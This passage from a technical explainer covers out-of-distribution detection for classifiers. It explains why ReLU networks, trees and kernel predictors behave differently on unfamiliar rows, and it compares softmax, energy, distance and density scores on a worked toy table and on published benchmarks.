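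The fixed value can still be high, though. Suppose that far from the training data, three of five networks assign a probability near 1 to one class and the other two do the same for another class. The averaged probabilities approach 0.6 and 0.4, and their entropy approaches 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. A detector could flag such a row. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but whether the score settles above the detector's threshold depends on how much the networks disagree.

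The assumption does not always hold. If a boundary between two classes runs parallel to the growing column, the model can remain uncertain about a row near that boundary however far the row moves. In one two-column illustration, Ulmer and Cinà found that about 6.3% of the plotted points broke the assumption. They also found fewer regions of constant uncertainty in an anchored ensemble, whose training keeps each network close to a different random starting point. The theorem does not cover categorical columns, which cannot grow without limit, and Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

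A decision tree compares one column at a time with a threshold. Once a value passes the last threshold in its column, increasing it further doesn't change the prediction. The same is true of models that add or average many trees. A tree for the toy table might assign a row to the second class if its first value exceeds 3, and otherwise to the third class if its second value exceeds 3. This tree would give rows B and C exactly the same probabilities as an ordinary row of the second class.

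**Kernel-like predictors.** A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network, such as TabPFN, that predicts for a new table from labelled example rows without retraining. The example rows are its context. Wu and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which each context row votes for its own class:

p(y|x) = (απ_y + total weight of context rows with label y) / (α + total weight of all context rows).

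Here π_y is the prior probability of class y, and α is the strength of the prior. The weight of a context row falls towards zero as its distance from x increases, so the probabilities approach the prior when x is far from every context row.

For the toy table, take 100 context rows per class, equal priors, α = 1 and a weight of exp(−d²/2) at distance d. At the second centre, the context rows of that class have a total weight of about 50, so the probability is about 50.3/51, or 0.99. At row C, the total weight is about 0.006, and the probability is 0.34. The models then give these highest class probabilities:

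| Row | Exact linear scores | Single tree | Kernel predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second centre, (6,0) | above 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| Row A, (3,3) | 0.33 | 0.997 | 0.33 |
| Row C, (12,0) | above 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.34 |
| Row B, (60,0) | above 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.33 |

Using low confidence as the score detects all three unfamiliar rows with the kernel predictor, but only row A with the linear scores and none with the tree. The kernel predictor's advantage also depends on the prior. If the prior gave one class 90%, distant rows would get a confidence of 0.9, higher than that of many ID rows near a class boundary.

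Hein and colleagues prove a similar result for networks built from Gaussian kernels, whose probabilities approach 1/K for K classes. The result depends on these kernels decaying with distance. Networks built from kernels that grow with distance behave quite differently, as some measurements on TabPFN illustrate.

### From theory to real tables

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà tested extreme values on hospital records in *Trust Issues* (2020), and Ulmer and Cinà's theorem later explained the results. They used two collections of intensive-care stays, MIMIC-III with 21,139 stays and eICU with 38,072. The models used the first 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Each stay had 588 columns, with six statistics computed over seven time windows for each of 14 clinical variables.

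The scaling test multiplied one randomly chosen column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test row, then measured the AUROC between the altered and original rows. This was repeated 100 times per model and factor, each time with a different column. A good detector should improve as the factor increases, but most got worse and fell well below 0.5. The models were therefore usually more certain about the corrupted patients than about the real ones, as the ReLU argument predicts.

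There were four exceptions. Two of them, an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis, did not use the classifier. The autoencoder is a network that compresses and reconstructs each row, and its score is the reconstruction error. Probabilistic principal component analysis is a simple density model. The other two exceptions were the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a distribution for each network weight. Bayes-by-Backprop did poorly at the original task of predicting death on MIMIC-III, with an AUROC of 0.63, while the other models reached 0.84 to 0.85. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it succeeded at detection because it underfit.

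Their other tests show that detection is still hard without extreme values. They excluded whole patient groups from training, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and then tried to detect them. On MIMIC-III, only newborns were easy to detect. For emergency admissions, 59% of the columns differed significantly from those of the remaining patients, yet the detectors did little better than guessing. With thousands of patients, a statistical test can find a significant difference between two averages even when the groups overlap almost completely. The autoencoder and the density model, which detect extreme values easily but struggle with unusual combinations of ordinary values, also failed on most groups.

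A later benchmark of medical tables, *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), also contains many results near chance. Results for tabular foundation models since then have been less uniform than either the ReLU theorem or the kernel model would imply.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives some support to the idea that predictions for distant rows return to the average. It proves that a network with a single attention layer gives the same prediction to all sufficiently distant rows. The proof assumes that such a row puts nearly equal weight on every context row, and whether this holds depends on how the network encodes distant rows. Real models have many layers, and the paper presents the result as the limit of a trend, not as a description of experiments.

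*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) measured this trend for regression, where the model predicts a number. The test rows lay in random directions from the best training row, with 450 rows at each of seven step sizes. As the average distance to the nearest training row rose from 88 to 541, TabPFN's average prediction moved from 1.21 × 10¹⁹ to 1.51 × 10¹⁹, close to the training mean of 1.41 × 10¹⁹. Over the same distances, the average prediction of a network built from cubic kernels, which grow with distance, went from 2.3 × 10¹⁷ to −6.6 × 10¹⁹. This sixfold increase in distance is moderate compared with multiplying a column by 10,000.

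Other results contradict the kernel model. *TabularMath* (2026) tested nine tabular methods on tables generated from maths word problems, with some answers larger than any in training. TabPFN v2.5 followed the trend beyond the training range and had a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and always predicting the training maximum scores −1.67. It got only 7.8% of those larger answers exactly right, so it extrapolated the trend better than the exact rule. Tree ensembles can't predict above the training maximum and got at most 0.2% right.

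Wu and colleagues found three classification tables on which TabPFN gave higher confidence to rows far from the context than to nearby rows. On those tables, the highest class probability had an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.23. A tabular foundation model's confidence can therefore rise or fall with distance, and an operator can't tell which from the model type alone.

### Mixed columns and missing values

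Real tables also contain categories, whose probabilities depend on how finely the table divides them. Suppose 30% of lamps are blue and 70% are red. If the table splits red into 100 equally common shades, each shade has a probability of 0.7%, so a scarlet lamp looks much rarer than a blue one. Le Lan and Dinh make this point about discrete data in general.

A new category can be strong evidence of an unknown class if the encoding preserves it. A common encoding creates one column per known category and puts a 1 in the matching column. A new category then gives zeros in all of these columns, which no training row has. But if the software assigns new categories to an existing group called "other", the new category gets the same encoding as the rest of that group.

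When values are missing, even a change of units can change which listings look more typical. Suppose 10% of listings have no price, and the density at $1 is 0.018 per dollar. A listing without a price looks more typical than one priced at $1, because 0.1 is greater than 0.018. If we measure prices in hundreds of dollars, the density at $1 becomes 1.8, and the listing without a price looks less typical. This happens because we are comparing a probability with a density, and only the density depends on the unit.

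Most models need a number in place of the missing value. Ulmer and colleagues used the column's mean, a common choice that replaces an unknown value with a very ordinary one. In the toy table, the mean of the first column is 2, so if row B arrives without its first value, it becomes (2,0), well inside the first cloud. Their table retained some information about missing data because the number of measurements was one of the six statistics. A separate column that records whether a value was missing serves the same purpose.

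### Heavy tails and clipping

Some ID columns have heavy tails, so values far above the bulk of the data are rare but expected. In a column where the probability of exceeding x is 1/x for every x above 1, a new ID value that exceeds the training maximum has a one-half probability of being more than twice that maximum. For 1,000 standard normal values, the maximum is typically around 3.2, and the corresponding probability is about one in ten million. A value at twice the training maximum is therefore much stronger evidence of an OOD row in the normal column than in the heavy-tailed one. The tail is also the hardest part of a column to estimate, because few training rows fall there.

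Heavy tails also distort standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Take 999 values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and add one value of 1,000. The standard deviation increases to about 32. A new value of 20, which would have been 20 standard deviations from the mean, is now 0.6 standard deviations away.

Practitioners often clip unbounded columns, replacing every value above a chosen limit with the limit. This can make a classifier more stable, because a ReLU network can then no longer extrapolate linearly past the limit, but it can also remove information that would help detect OOD rows. In the toy table, the 99th percentile of the first column is about 7.9. Clipping there turns rows B and C into (7.9, 0), along with ID rows that were (8, 0) or (9, 0), so no later step can tell them apart. A detector that flags every clipped value would catch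 rows B and C, but it would also flag 1% of the ID rows.

A quantile transform replaces each value with the share of training values at or below it. The largest training value and anything above it, whether 12 or 60, therefore become 1. In theory, using the exact cumulative distribution instead would keep different values different. However, the transformed column would have the same density everywhere, so density could not rank the values. Le Lan and Dinh use this as their simplest example of how a change of representation can defeat a density detector. In practice, rounding would also erase the difference. For a standard normal column, the exact results for 12 and 60 are so close to 1 that double-precision numbers store both as 1.

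Checking for extreme values before any clipping or transformation is therefore safer. One rule is to flag a row if any of its raw values lies outside the training range of its column. With n training rows, a new exchangeable row falls outside the range of a given column with probability at most 2/(n + 1). This bound holds even for heavy tails, but the probabilities can add up across columns. With the 588 columns and roughly 14,800 training rows of MIMIC-III in the scaling test, the overall false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. In the toy table, the rule flags rows B and C but misses row A, because both of its values are well within the training range.

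## Scores computed from a classifier's output

To flag row A, a detector has to use both columns together. A trained classifier already computes numbers that depend on several columns at once, and the simplest detection scores reuse them.

A neural classifier for K known classes computes one number per class, z₁ to z_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The five scores below are computed from the logits or the probabilities, with signs chosen so that a higher value means the input is more likely to be OOD. H is entropy, and p̄ is the average of the probabilities from several networks.

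| Score | Formula | Assumption about unknown rows |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max p_k | The classifier is undecided about them |
| Entropy | H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k | They spread the probability over many classes |
| Maximum logit | −max z_k | No known class gets a large logit |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_k) | The logits are low overall |
| Ensemble disagreement | H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the networks | Networks trained on the same task disagree about them |

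Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. They warned that its absolute value is a poor measure of confidence, and claimed only that it tends to be lower for OOD and misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones. They also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals log K minus the entropy, and got very similar results. The two scores can still rank individual inputs differently. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have a lower maximum than 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, which suggests an OOD input, but they also have a lower entropy (0.69 against 1.00), which suggests the opposite.

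The maximum logit is meant for data sets with many similar classes. A classifier with dozens of dog breeds may split its probability among five of them, so an ordinary photograph of a dog gets a low maximum probability. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that switching to the maximum logit raised the mean AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the switch made almost no difference (0.901 against 0.902). The next-highest logits may also be useful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combined several of the top logits and reduced FPR95 on ImageNet-1K by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone.

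Energy uses all the logits, but the largest one dominates. The sum inside the logarithm is between exp(max z_k) and K times that, so the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that the logarithm of the maximum probability is the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp. Both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction can cancel useful evidence. In one of its examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

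For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six OOD image sets, using energy instead of maximum probability as the score lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on the sets of textures and house numbers.

### The scores on the toy table

The exact logits for the toy table are 0, 6x₁ − 18 and 6x₂ − 18, where x₁ and x₂ are the two columns. The table shows the maximum logit and the log-sum-exp without their minus signs, so a higher value of either score means a more typical input.

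| Row | Logits | Maximum probability | Entropy | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First centre, (0,0) | 0, −18, −18 | about 1 | about 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Second centre, (6,0) | 0, 18, −18 | about 1 | about 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Row A, (3,3) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Row C, (12,0) | 0, 54, −18 | about 1 | about 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Row B, (60,0) | 0, 342, −18 | about 1 | about 0 | 342 | 342 |

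Maximum probability and entropy catch row A but miss rows B and C. The maximum logit and energy miss all three. Row B, the most extreme of the three, has the highest value in both columns, for the same reason that ReLU networks become more confident far from their training data. Row A has the same maximum logit as the first centre and a higher log-sum-exp, 1.10 against about 0. About 99.8% of the rows of the first class have a lower log-sum-exp than row A, so a detector using energy would have to flag nearly that whole class, a third of all ID rows, before it flagged row A.

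Ensemble disagreement requires several networks. Suppose three networks have the logits (2,0,0), (0,2,0) and (0,0,2) at row A. Each gives its highest-scoring class a probability of 0.79 and has an entropy of 0.67. The averaged probabilities are all 1/3, with an entropy of 1.10, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two entropies, is 0.43. With unlimited training data, three well-fitted networks would all learn the exact logits, and the disagreement at row A would be zero. At rows C and B it is close to zero anyway, because networks with slightly different slopes still all give the second class a probability near 1.

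### Why energy need not follow the density

Liu and colleagues present energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. They argue that training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, with the net effect of lowering the energy of ID inputs. This may well happen in practice, but minimizing the training loss does not require it.

The loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities. If we add the same function g(x) to every logit, each exponential gains a factor exp(g(x)), which cancels in the softmax. The probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the log-sum-exp increases by g(x). Since g can be any function of x, the same class probabilities are compatible with any ranking by energy.

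For the toy table we can work out which g is missing. Up to a constant, the log density of a row together with class k is minus half the squared distance to that class's centre. For the second class this is

−((x₁ − 6)² + x₂²)/2 = 6x₁ − 18 − (x₁² + x₂²)/2.

The first part is the logit in the table. The last part is the same for all three classes, so the classifier doesn't need it. Adding it to every logit turns the log-sum-exp into the log density, up to a constant:

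| Row | Log-sum-exp | After adding −(x₁² + x₂²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| First centre | about 0 | about 0 |
| Second centre | 18 | 0 |
| Row A | 1.10 | −7.9 |
| Row C | 54 | −18 |
| Row B | 342 | −1,458 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold in the last column is about −3, so the detector now catches all three rows. Both versions classify every row identically.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses this freedom to train one network as both a classifier and a density model. This training fixes g, but Liu and colleagues note that it requires estimating a density over the whole input space, which can be intractable or unstable. The score also depends on the input's units again, as any density does.

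Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, remove the freedom by restricting the network. The network turns each input into an embedding, a vector of numbers with length one, and each logit measures how closely the embedding's direction matches that of a class. If the embeddings of each class follow a particular bell-shaped distribution on the sphere and the classes are equally common, the log-sum-exp equals the log density of the embedding, up to scale and a constant. This is not the density of the original row. In the toy example, if the embedding were the row rescaled to length one, rows B and C would coincide with the second centre.

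*TriScore* (2026) proposes a smaller correction. It observes that some classes get systematically larger logits whatever the input, and subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy. The toy table has this imbalance, with average logits of 0, −6 and −6. But after the subtraction, row A has a log-sum-exp of 6.7 and the first centre still has about 0, so the gap widens in the wrong direction. The correction fails here because the subtracted averages are constants, which can't replace a term that varies with x.

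Energy can still be a useful score on images. In Burapacheep and Li's comparison on ImageNet with a standard network, energy did better than maximum probability on the easier, far-OOD sets, with an average FPR95 of 38% against 51%. It did slightly worse on NINCO, a harder, near-OOD set, with 61% against 57%. Neither result follows from a link between energy and the density.

### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

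A more general objection applies to every score in the first table. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong kind of model for the task, so a better formula cannot repair it. A version also appeared at a machine-learning conference as a position paper, *Position* (2025). The argument has two parts, and the first concerns what the classifier learns:

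1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its known classes apart.
2. It therefore has no reason to learn features that don't help with this, where features are the values in the network's last layer before the logits.
3. An unknown class may differ from a known class only in what the classifier has not learned.
4. Its rows then have the same features as rows of the known class. They also have the same logits, because the classifier computes the logits from the features.
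5. No score computed from the features or logits can separate the two groups.

Suppose the toy table had a third column, with values near 0 for all three known classes and near 50 for an unknown class. The exact classifier doesn't use this column because it doesn't help to separate the known classes. An unknown row at (6, 0, 50) then gets the same logits as the second centre, and all five scores accept it. A range check on the raw column would flag the row.

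The second part applies even when the features do differ. Output-based scores measure label uncertainty (doubt about which known class is correct), not whether the row belongs to any known class. An ID row can be ambiguous between two known classes, and an OOD row can resemble just one.

Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector using the distance between features got an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs. In a similar test, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

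The second part used ImageNet photographs that show objects from several known classes. These are in-distribution (ID) by construction, but classifiers were much less certain about them than about other ID photographs. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of unknown classes, was only around 0.6. The opposite failure occurred with images of striped textures. Classifiers were so confident about these that the scores did little better than chance.

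They also tested 14 pretrained image models on three OOD sets. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for maximum probability and above 60% for entropy, maximum logit and energy. The results for a language model were worse. It was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but at the threshold used for FPR95 it accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI and 83% to 88% of those from QNLI. SNLI is a debatable OOD test because it has the same task and labels, applied to sentences from image captions. If only new classes count as OOD, accepting those examples is correct.

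A classifier may discard the information needed to tell OOD images from ID ones, but how often it does so has to be measured. To estimate this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector could not do because it has no OOD images. They attribute the remaining errors to indistinguishable features. This is an approximation, because a more flexible classifier might separate some of them.

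Much of the gap instead arose because the features differed in only a few directions, and the detector had no information about which ones. Using the OOD images to select the useful directions improved the distance detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions selected for one OOD set made detection worse on others. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a similar gap on newsgroup posts. For a held-out group about Mac hardware, detectors without OOD labels got AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear classifier with labels got 0.88 using measurements of how the network responds when parts of it are switched off.

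In these cases the network had kept the information, but the detector lacked a description of the unknown class. Any detector built from ID data alone has this problem, even a perfect density model. A classifier also loses information when it discards a column, as it does with the third column of the extended toy table.

### Attempts to repair the scores

Li and colleagues go through the usual improvements and argue that none of them changes what the model is trained to do.

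More varied training data makes a network more likely to learn different features, and Li and colleagues agree that it generally helps. On ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 was between 83% and 86% for the small network ResNet-18 and between 45% and 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. Even the large model had more than 5% error in the linear test with OOD labels, and the best real detector did considerably worse than that. Some apparent gains from scale may also come from exposure to the "unknown" classes, since detection improved sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

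Later work supports the view that scale alone is not enough. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its OOD images from inside the ImageNet-1K validation set and tests 21 scores on each of its supervised models. The best combination, the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 with a distance score, still accepted 64% of the OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 80% for the best result on ResNet-50. In a study of 56 models, *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that higher accuracy from more sophisticated training could harm detection. The pairing of model and score accounted for over 20% of the variation in detection performance, so a score that works well on one network may work poorly on another.

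**Hybrid scores.** Adding a distance score to an output-based one helps if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tried a simple sum of the two and the established hybrid ViM. Both helped some models on texture images, but neither was consistently better than its simpler alternatives on the other sets. If an unknown class has the same features as a known one, both scores in the hybrid fail to detect it.

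**Outlier exposure** adds OOD examples to training and teaches the classifier to give every class equal probability on them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved detection on most of the unknown-class sets but not on handwritten digits, which are very unlike natural photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the known classes, because a network that has learned to be uncertain about unfamiliar images is also uncertain about unfamiliar images of known classes, such as dogs.

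**An extra class.** A classifier can be given an "unknown" label instead of being required to output equal probabilities. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown label, and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

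**Ensembles.** Disagreement between networks reflects uncertainty about which model is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many plausible sets of weights, to three classes of image. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single model. Disagreement likewise disappears at row A of the toy table with enough data, although the row is no less unusual.

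### What label uncertainty can still detect

Li and colleagues acknowledge that these scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. One condition is that the unknown rows lie between the known classes. In the toy table, a 5% false-alarm rate for maximum probability puts the threshold at about 0.9993. The detector then catches about 84% of an unknown class centred on row A, but practically none of one centred on row C. The score is therefore useful to someone who has reason to expect unknowns like those around row A.

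Another defence is that the user may care about wrong predictions more than about where a row came from. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured both tasks with the same score. Of the tests listed here, it was better at finding errors on the newsgroup posts and parts of speech, and better at finding OOD inputs on the rest:

| Classifier | AUROC for its own errors | AUROC for OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.93 | 0.96 |
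| CIFAR-100 images | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, tested on other collections of reviews | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Reuters news stories, two of eight subjects held out | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Reuters news stories, 12 of 52 subjects held out | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Newsgroup posts, five subjects held out | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Parts of speech in news text, tested on tweets | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| The same, tested on weblogs | 0.96 | 0.61 |

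From this point of view, some of the behaviour that Li and colleagues report as failure is reasonable. A photograph that shows two known objects is ID, but the classifier may well choose the wrong one, so it makes sense to send the photograph to a human. It also makes sense to accept a lamp from an unfamiliar seller if the classifier recognises it as a lamp.

The defence applies only to rows from the known classes. For these rows, one minus the maximum probability is the chance of an error if the probabilities are accurate. For a row from an unknown class, every available label is wrong, so the true chance of an error is 100%. The toy classifier's estimate is close to zero at rows B and C.

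DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, build the connection with errors into training. Their network has an additional output c, between 0 and 1, and its prediction during training becomes

c × (its own probabilities) + (1 − c) × (the correct answer).

A penalty proportional to −log c discourages the network from using this help, so it minimizes its loss by lowering c only on inputs it is likely to get wrong. After training, a low c marks an input as OOD. DeVries and Taylor report that this score beat both maximum probability and ODIN in almost all of their image tests. They also found that misclassified ID images can replace OOD images when choosing the threshold, so no OOD images have to be collected.

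This method uses the classifier's own mistakes as a proxy for the unknown class, so it needs enough of them. DeVries and Taylor had to distort their training images heavily, because a network that fits every training image makes no mistakes to learn from. The toy classifier makes very few mistakes, and nearly all are close to a boundary between two known classes. A threshold chosen from the misclassified rows would suit an unknown class near row A but would provide no information about rows like B and C.

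## Scores computed from distance and density

The toy classifier fails on rows B and C because it only compares the known classes with one another. A detector can instead measure how far a row is from the training data. In the toy table, 95% of the rows of a class fall within 2.45 units of its centre. Row A is 4.24 units from the nearest centre, row C is 6 and row B is 54, so a detector that flags every row more than 2.45 units from the nearest centre catches all three.

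The toy table makes this easy, since both columns matter and both have the same spread. Real tables mix units, contain classes of odd shapes and include columns that have nothing to do with the classes. The common scores cope with this differently:

| Score | A row looks unfamiliar if | Effect of multiplying a column by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | It is many standard deviations from every class centre | None |
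| k-nearest-neighbour distance | Few training rows are close to it | The column counts for far more |
| Local outlier factor | Its surroundings are emptier than those of its neighbours | The column counts for far more |
| Isolation forest | A few random cuts separate it from the training rows | None |
| Autoencoder | Its values break the pattern the network learned | The column counts for far more |
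| Normalizing flow | The model gives it a low density | None in theory, since every density changes by the same factor |

### Distance from a class centre

Plain distance adds up squared differences in whatever units the columns use. A row at (0, 12) is 6 units from the third centre and easy to detect. If somebody records the second column in units a hundred times larger, the row becomes (0, 0.12), only 0.06 from that centre. The 95% radius is now about 1.96, nearly all of it due to the first column, so the detector accepts the row.

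The Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to the spread of the training data. For a row x, its square is

min over k of (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k),

where μ_k is the mean of class k and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies within the classes and how the columns vary together. For uncorrelated columns, the formula divides each difference by the column's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. For correlated columns, it also takes account of direction. Suppose two columns have a standard deviation of one and a correlation of 0.9. Rows (2,2) and (2,−2) are equally far from (0,0) in plain distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because high values in one column usually come with high values in the other.

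*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies this score to the layers of a neural classifier. At each layer, the method finds the closest class, changes the input slightly to bring it closer to that class, and computes the distance again. A logistic regression then combines the distances from all layers. The regression weights and the size of the change to the input need tuning. In *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Lee, Yu and Yu object that researchers had tuned such settings on part of the test set, including its OOD examples. An operator who doesn't know the unknown class can't tune the settings this way.

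### Distance from the nearest rows

The mean summarises some classes poorly. If the rows of a class form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, and a row there would score as the most typical under the Mahalanobis distance.

The k-nearest-neighbour score avoids this by using the distance r from x to its k-th nearest training row. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) describes this as an indirect density estimate. In a table with two columns and n training rows, k rows lie within a circle of radius r around x, so the density there is roughly k/(nπr²). With k = 1 and a threshold of τ, the score gives the detector that Garov and Chaudhuri proved reliable when no unknown row comes within τ of the ID data.

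*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) computes the score on a network's features after rescaling each feature vector to length one. Rescaling the raw toy table this way would be a mistake because it would move rows B and C onto the second centre. The first class surrounds the origin, so its rescaled rows would cover the whole unit circle, including the point where row A would land.

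Neighbour distances also mislead when some classes are tighter than others. Suppose the rows of one class are about 0.1 apart and those of another are about 1 apart. A new row 0.8 from the tight class is odd, but its neighbour distance is smaller than that of an ordinary row in the loose class. In 2000, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, introduced the local outlier factor, which compares a row with its own neighbourhood:

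1. Find the k nearest training rows of x.
2. For each neighbour o, take the distance from x to o, or the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour if that is larger. This keeps tiny distances from distorting the result.
3. Average these distances. The local density of x is one divided by the average.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of x.

A result near 1 means that the data around x is about as dense as the data around its neighbours. In the example, the odd row gets roughly 0.8/0.1 = 8 and the ordinary one about 1. The local outlier factor beat the Mahalanobis distance on high-dimensional data in the simulations of *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (2021).

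### Random cuts

An isolation forest scores a row by how few random cuts it takes to isolate it, without computing distances. To build each tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of training rows, often 256. It picks a random column and splits the rows at a random value between the column's smallest and largest values, then repeats both steps in each part until every row is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Rows in sparse regions end up alone after few cuts. A common version of the score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of cuts on the row's path across all trees and c is a typical path length, about 10.2 for 256 rows. A row with a typical path length scores 0.5, and one with half that length scores 0.71.

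Multiplying a column by 100 scales the cuts along with the values, so the score stays the same. Taking logs does change the score, as it does for a density. As with other tree models, no cut lies beyond the largest training value, so rows B and C get the same score.

Diers and Pigorsch fit the forest to a classifier's output probabilities instead of the original inputs. They report that this detects better than established methods on images, especially when the classifier has low accuracy. The toy classifier gives rows B and C the same probabilities as the second centre, so this forest would miss both.

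### Autoencoders and flows

An autoencoder's score is its reconstruction error, usually the average squared error over the n columns, (1/n) Σ (x_j − x̂_j)², where x̂_j is the reconstructed value of x_j. The network should learn the relations between columns in the ID data and so have higher error on rows that break them.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show how this goes wrong. The simplest case is principal component analysis, which compresses rows by projecting them onto a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Any row that already lies there has an error of zero, however far it is from the training data. For the toy table, the best line runs through (2,2) and contains every row whose two values add up to 4:

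| Row | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| First centre, (0,0) | 4 |
| Second centre, (6,0) | 1 |
| Row A, (3,3) | 1 |
| Row C, (12,0) | 16 |
| Row B, (60,0) | 784 |
| (62,−58) | 0 |

The score detects rows B and C. It ranks row A as more typical than the first centre, and it misses the point (62, −58), which is further away than row B.

Bouman and Heskes prove the same for linear autoencoders and find similar behaviour in small nonlinear ones. A ReLU autoencoder trained on rows with two equal values can reconstruct (1000,1000) perfectly even if no training value exceeds 10. This is consistent with the autoencoder's success with extreme values in Ulmer and colleagues' hospital experiments, which multiplied one column at a time. Doing so usually breaks that column's relation with the others. An unknown class whose columns all grow together would be a harder test.

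A normalizing flow estimates the density directly. It is an invertible network that turns each row x into a vector z of the same length, and training makes the vectors of ID rows look like standard normal noise. The log density of a row is then

log p(x) = log p_z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|.

The last term accounts for how much the network stretches space around x. For a single column with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, z is (x − 100)/20 and the stretching factor is 1/20. A value of 120 has z = 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242, so the density of x at 120 is 0.242/20, or about 0.012.

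Flows are known to fail on images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite a flow trained on CIFAR-10 that gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images in about 94% of pairs. They tested a flow on all 47 tables of ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. The flow had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, at 0.858, compared with 0.817 for the local outlier factor, 0.801 for the isolation forest and 0.772 for principal component analysis.

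Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images to size and correlation. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Their claim that the image failure is rare in tables also depends on a definition of failure that favours the flow. A case counts as a failure only if most other methods beat the flow and every method that does so wins by more than a set margin. On a table called yeast, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but one method beat it by only 0.0002, so the case did not count. Most of the other methods also scored below 0.5, which suggests that the table itself is hard.

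The ranking of methods depends on labelled anomalies, though not on that definition, because Kim and colleagues chose one group of settings per method to maximize its average AUROC over all the tables. Their flow's density score also works as a distance score. In their design, the stretching term is the same for every row, so with standard normal noise the density ranks rows by how far z is from the origin.

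### What irrelevant columns do

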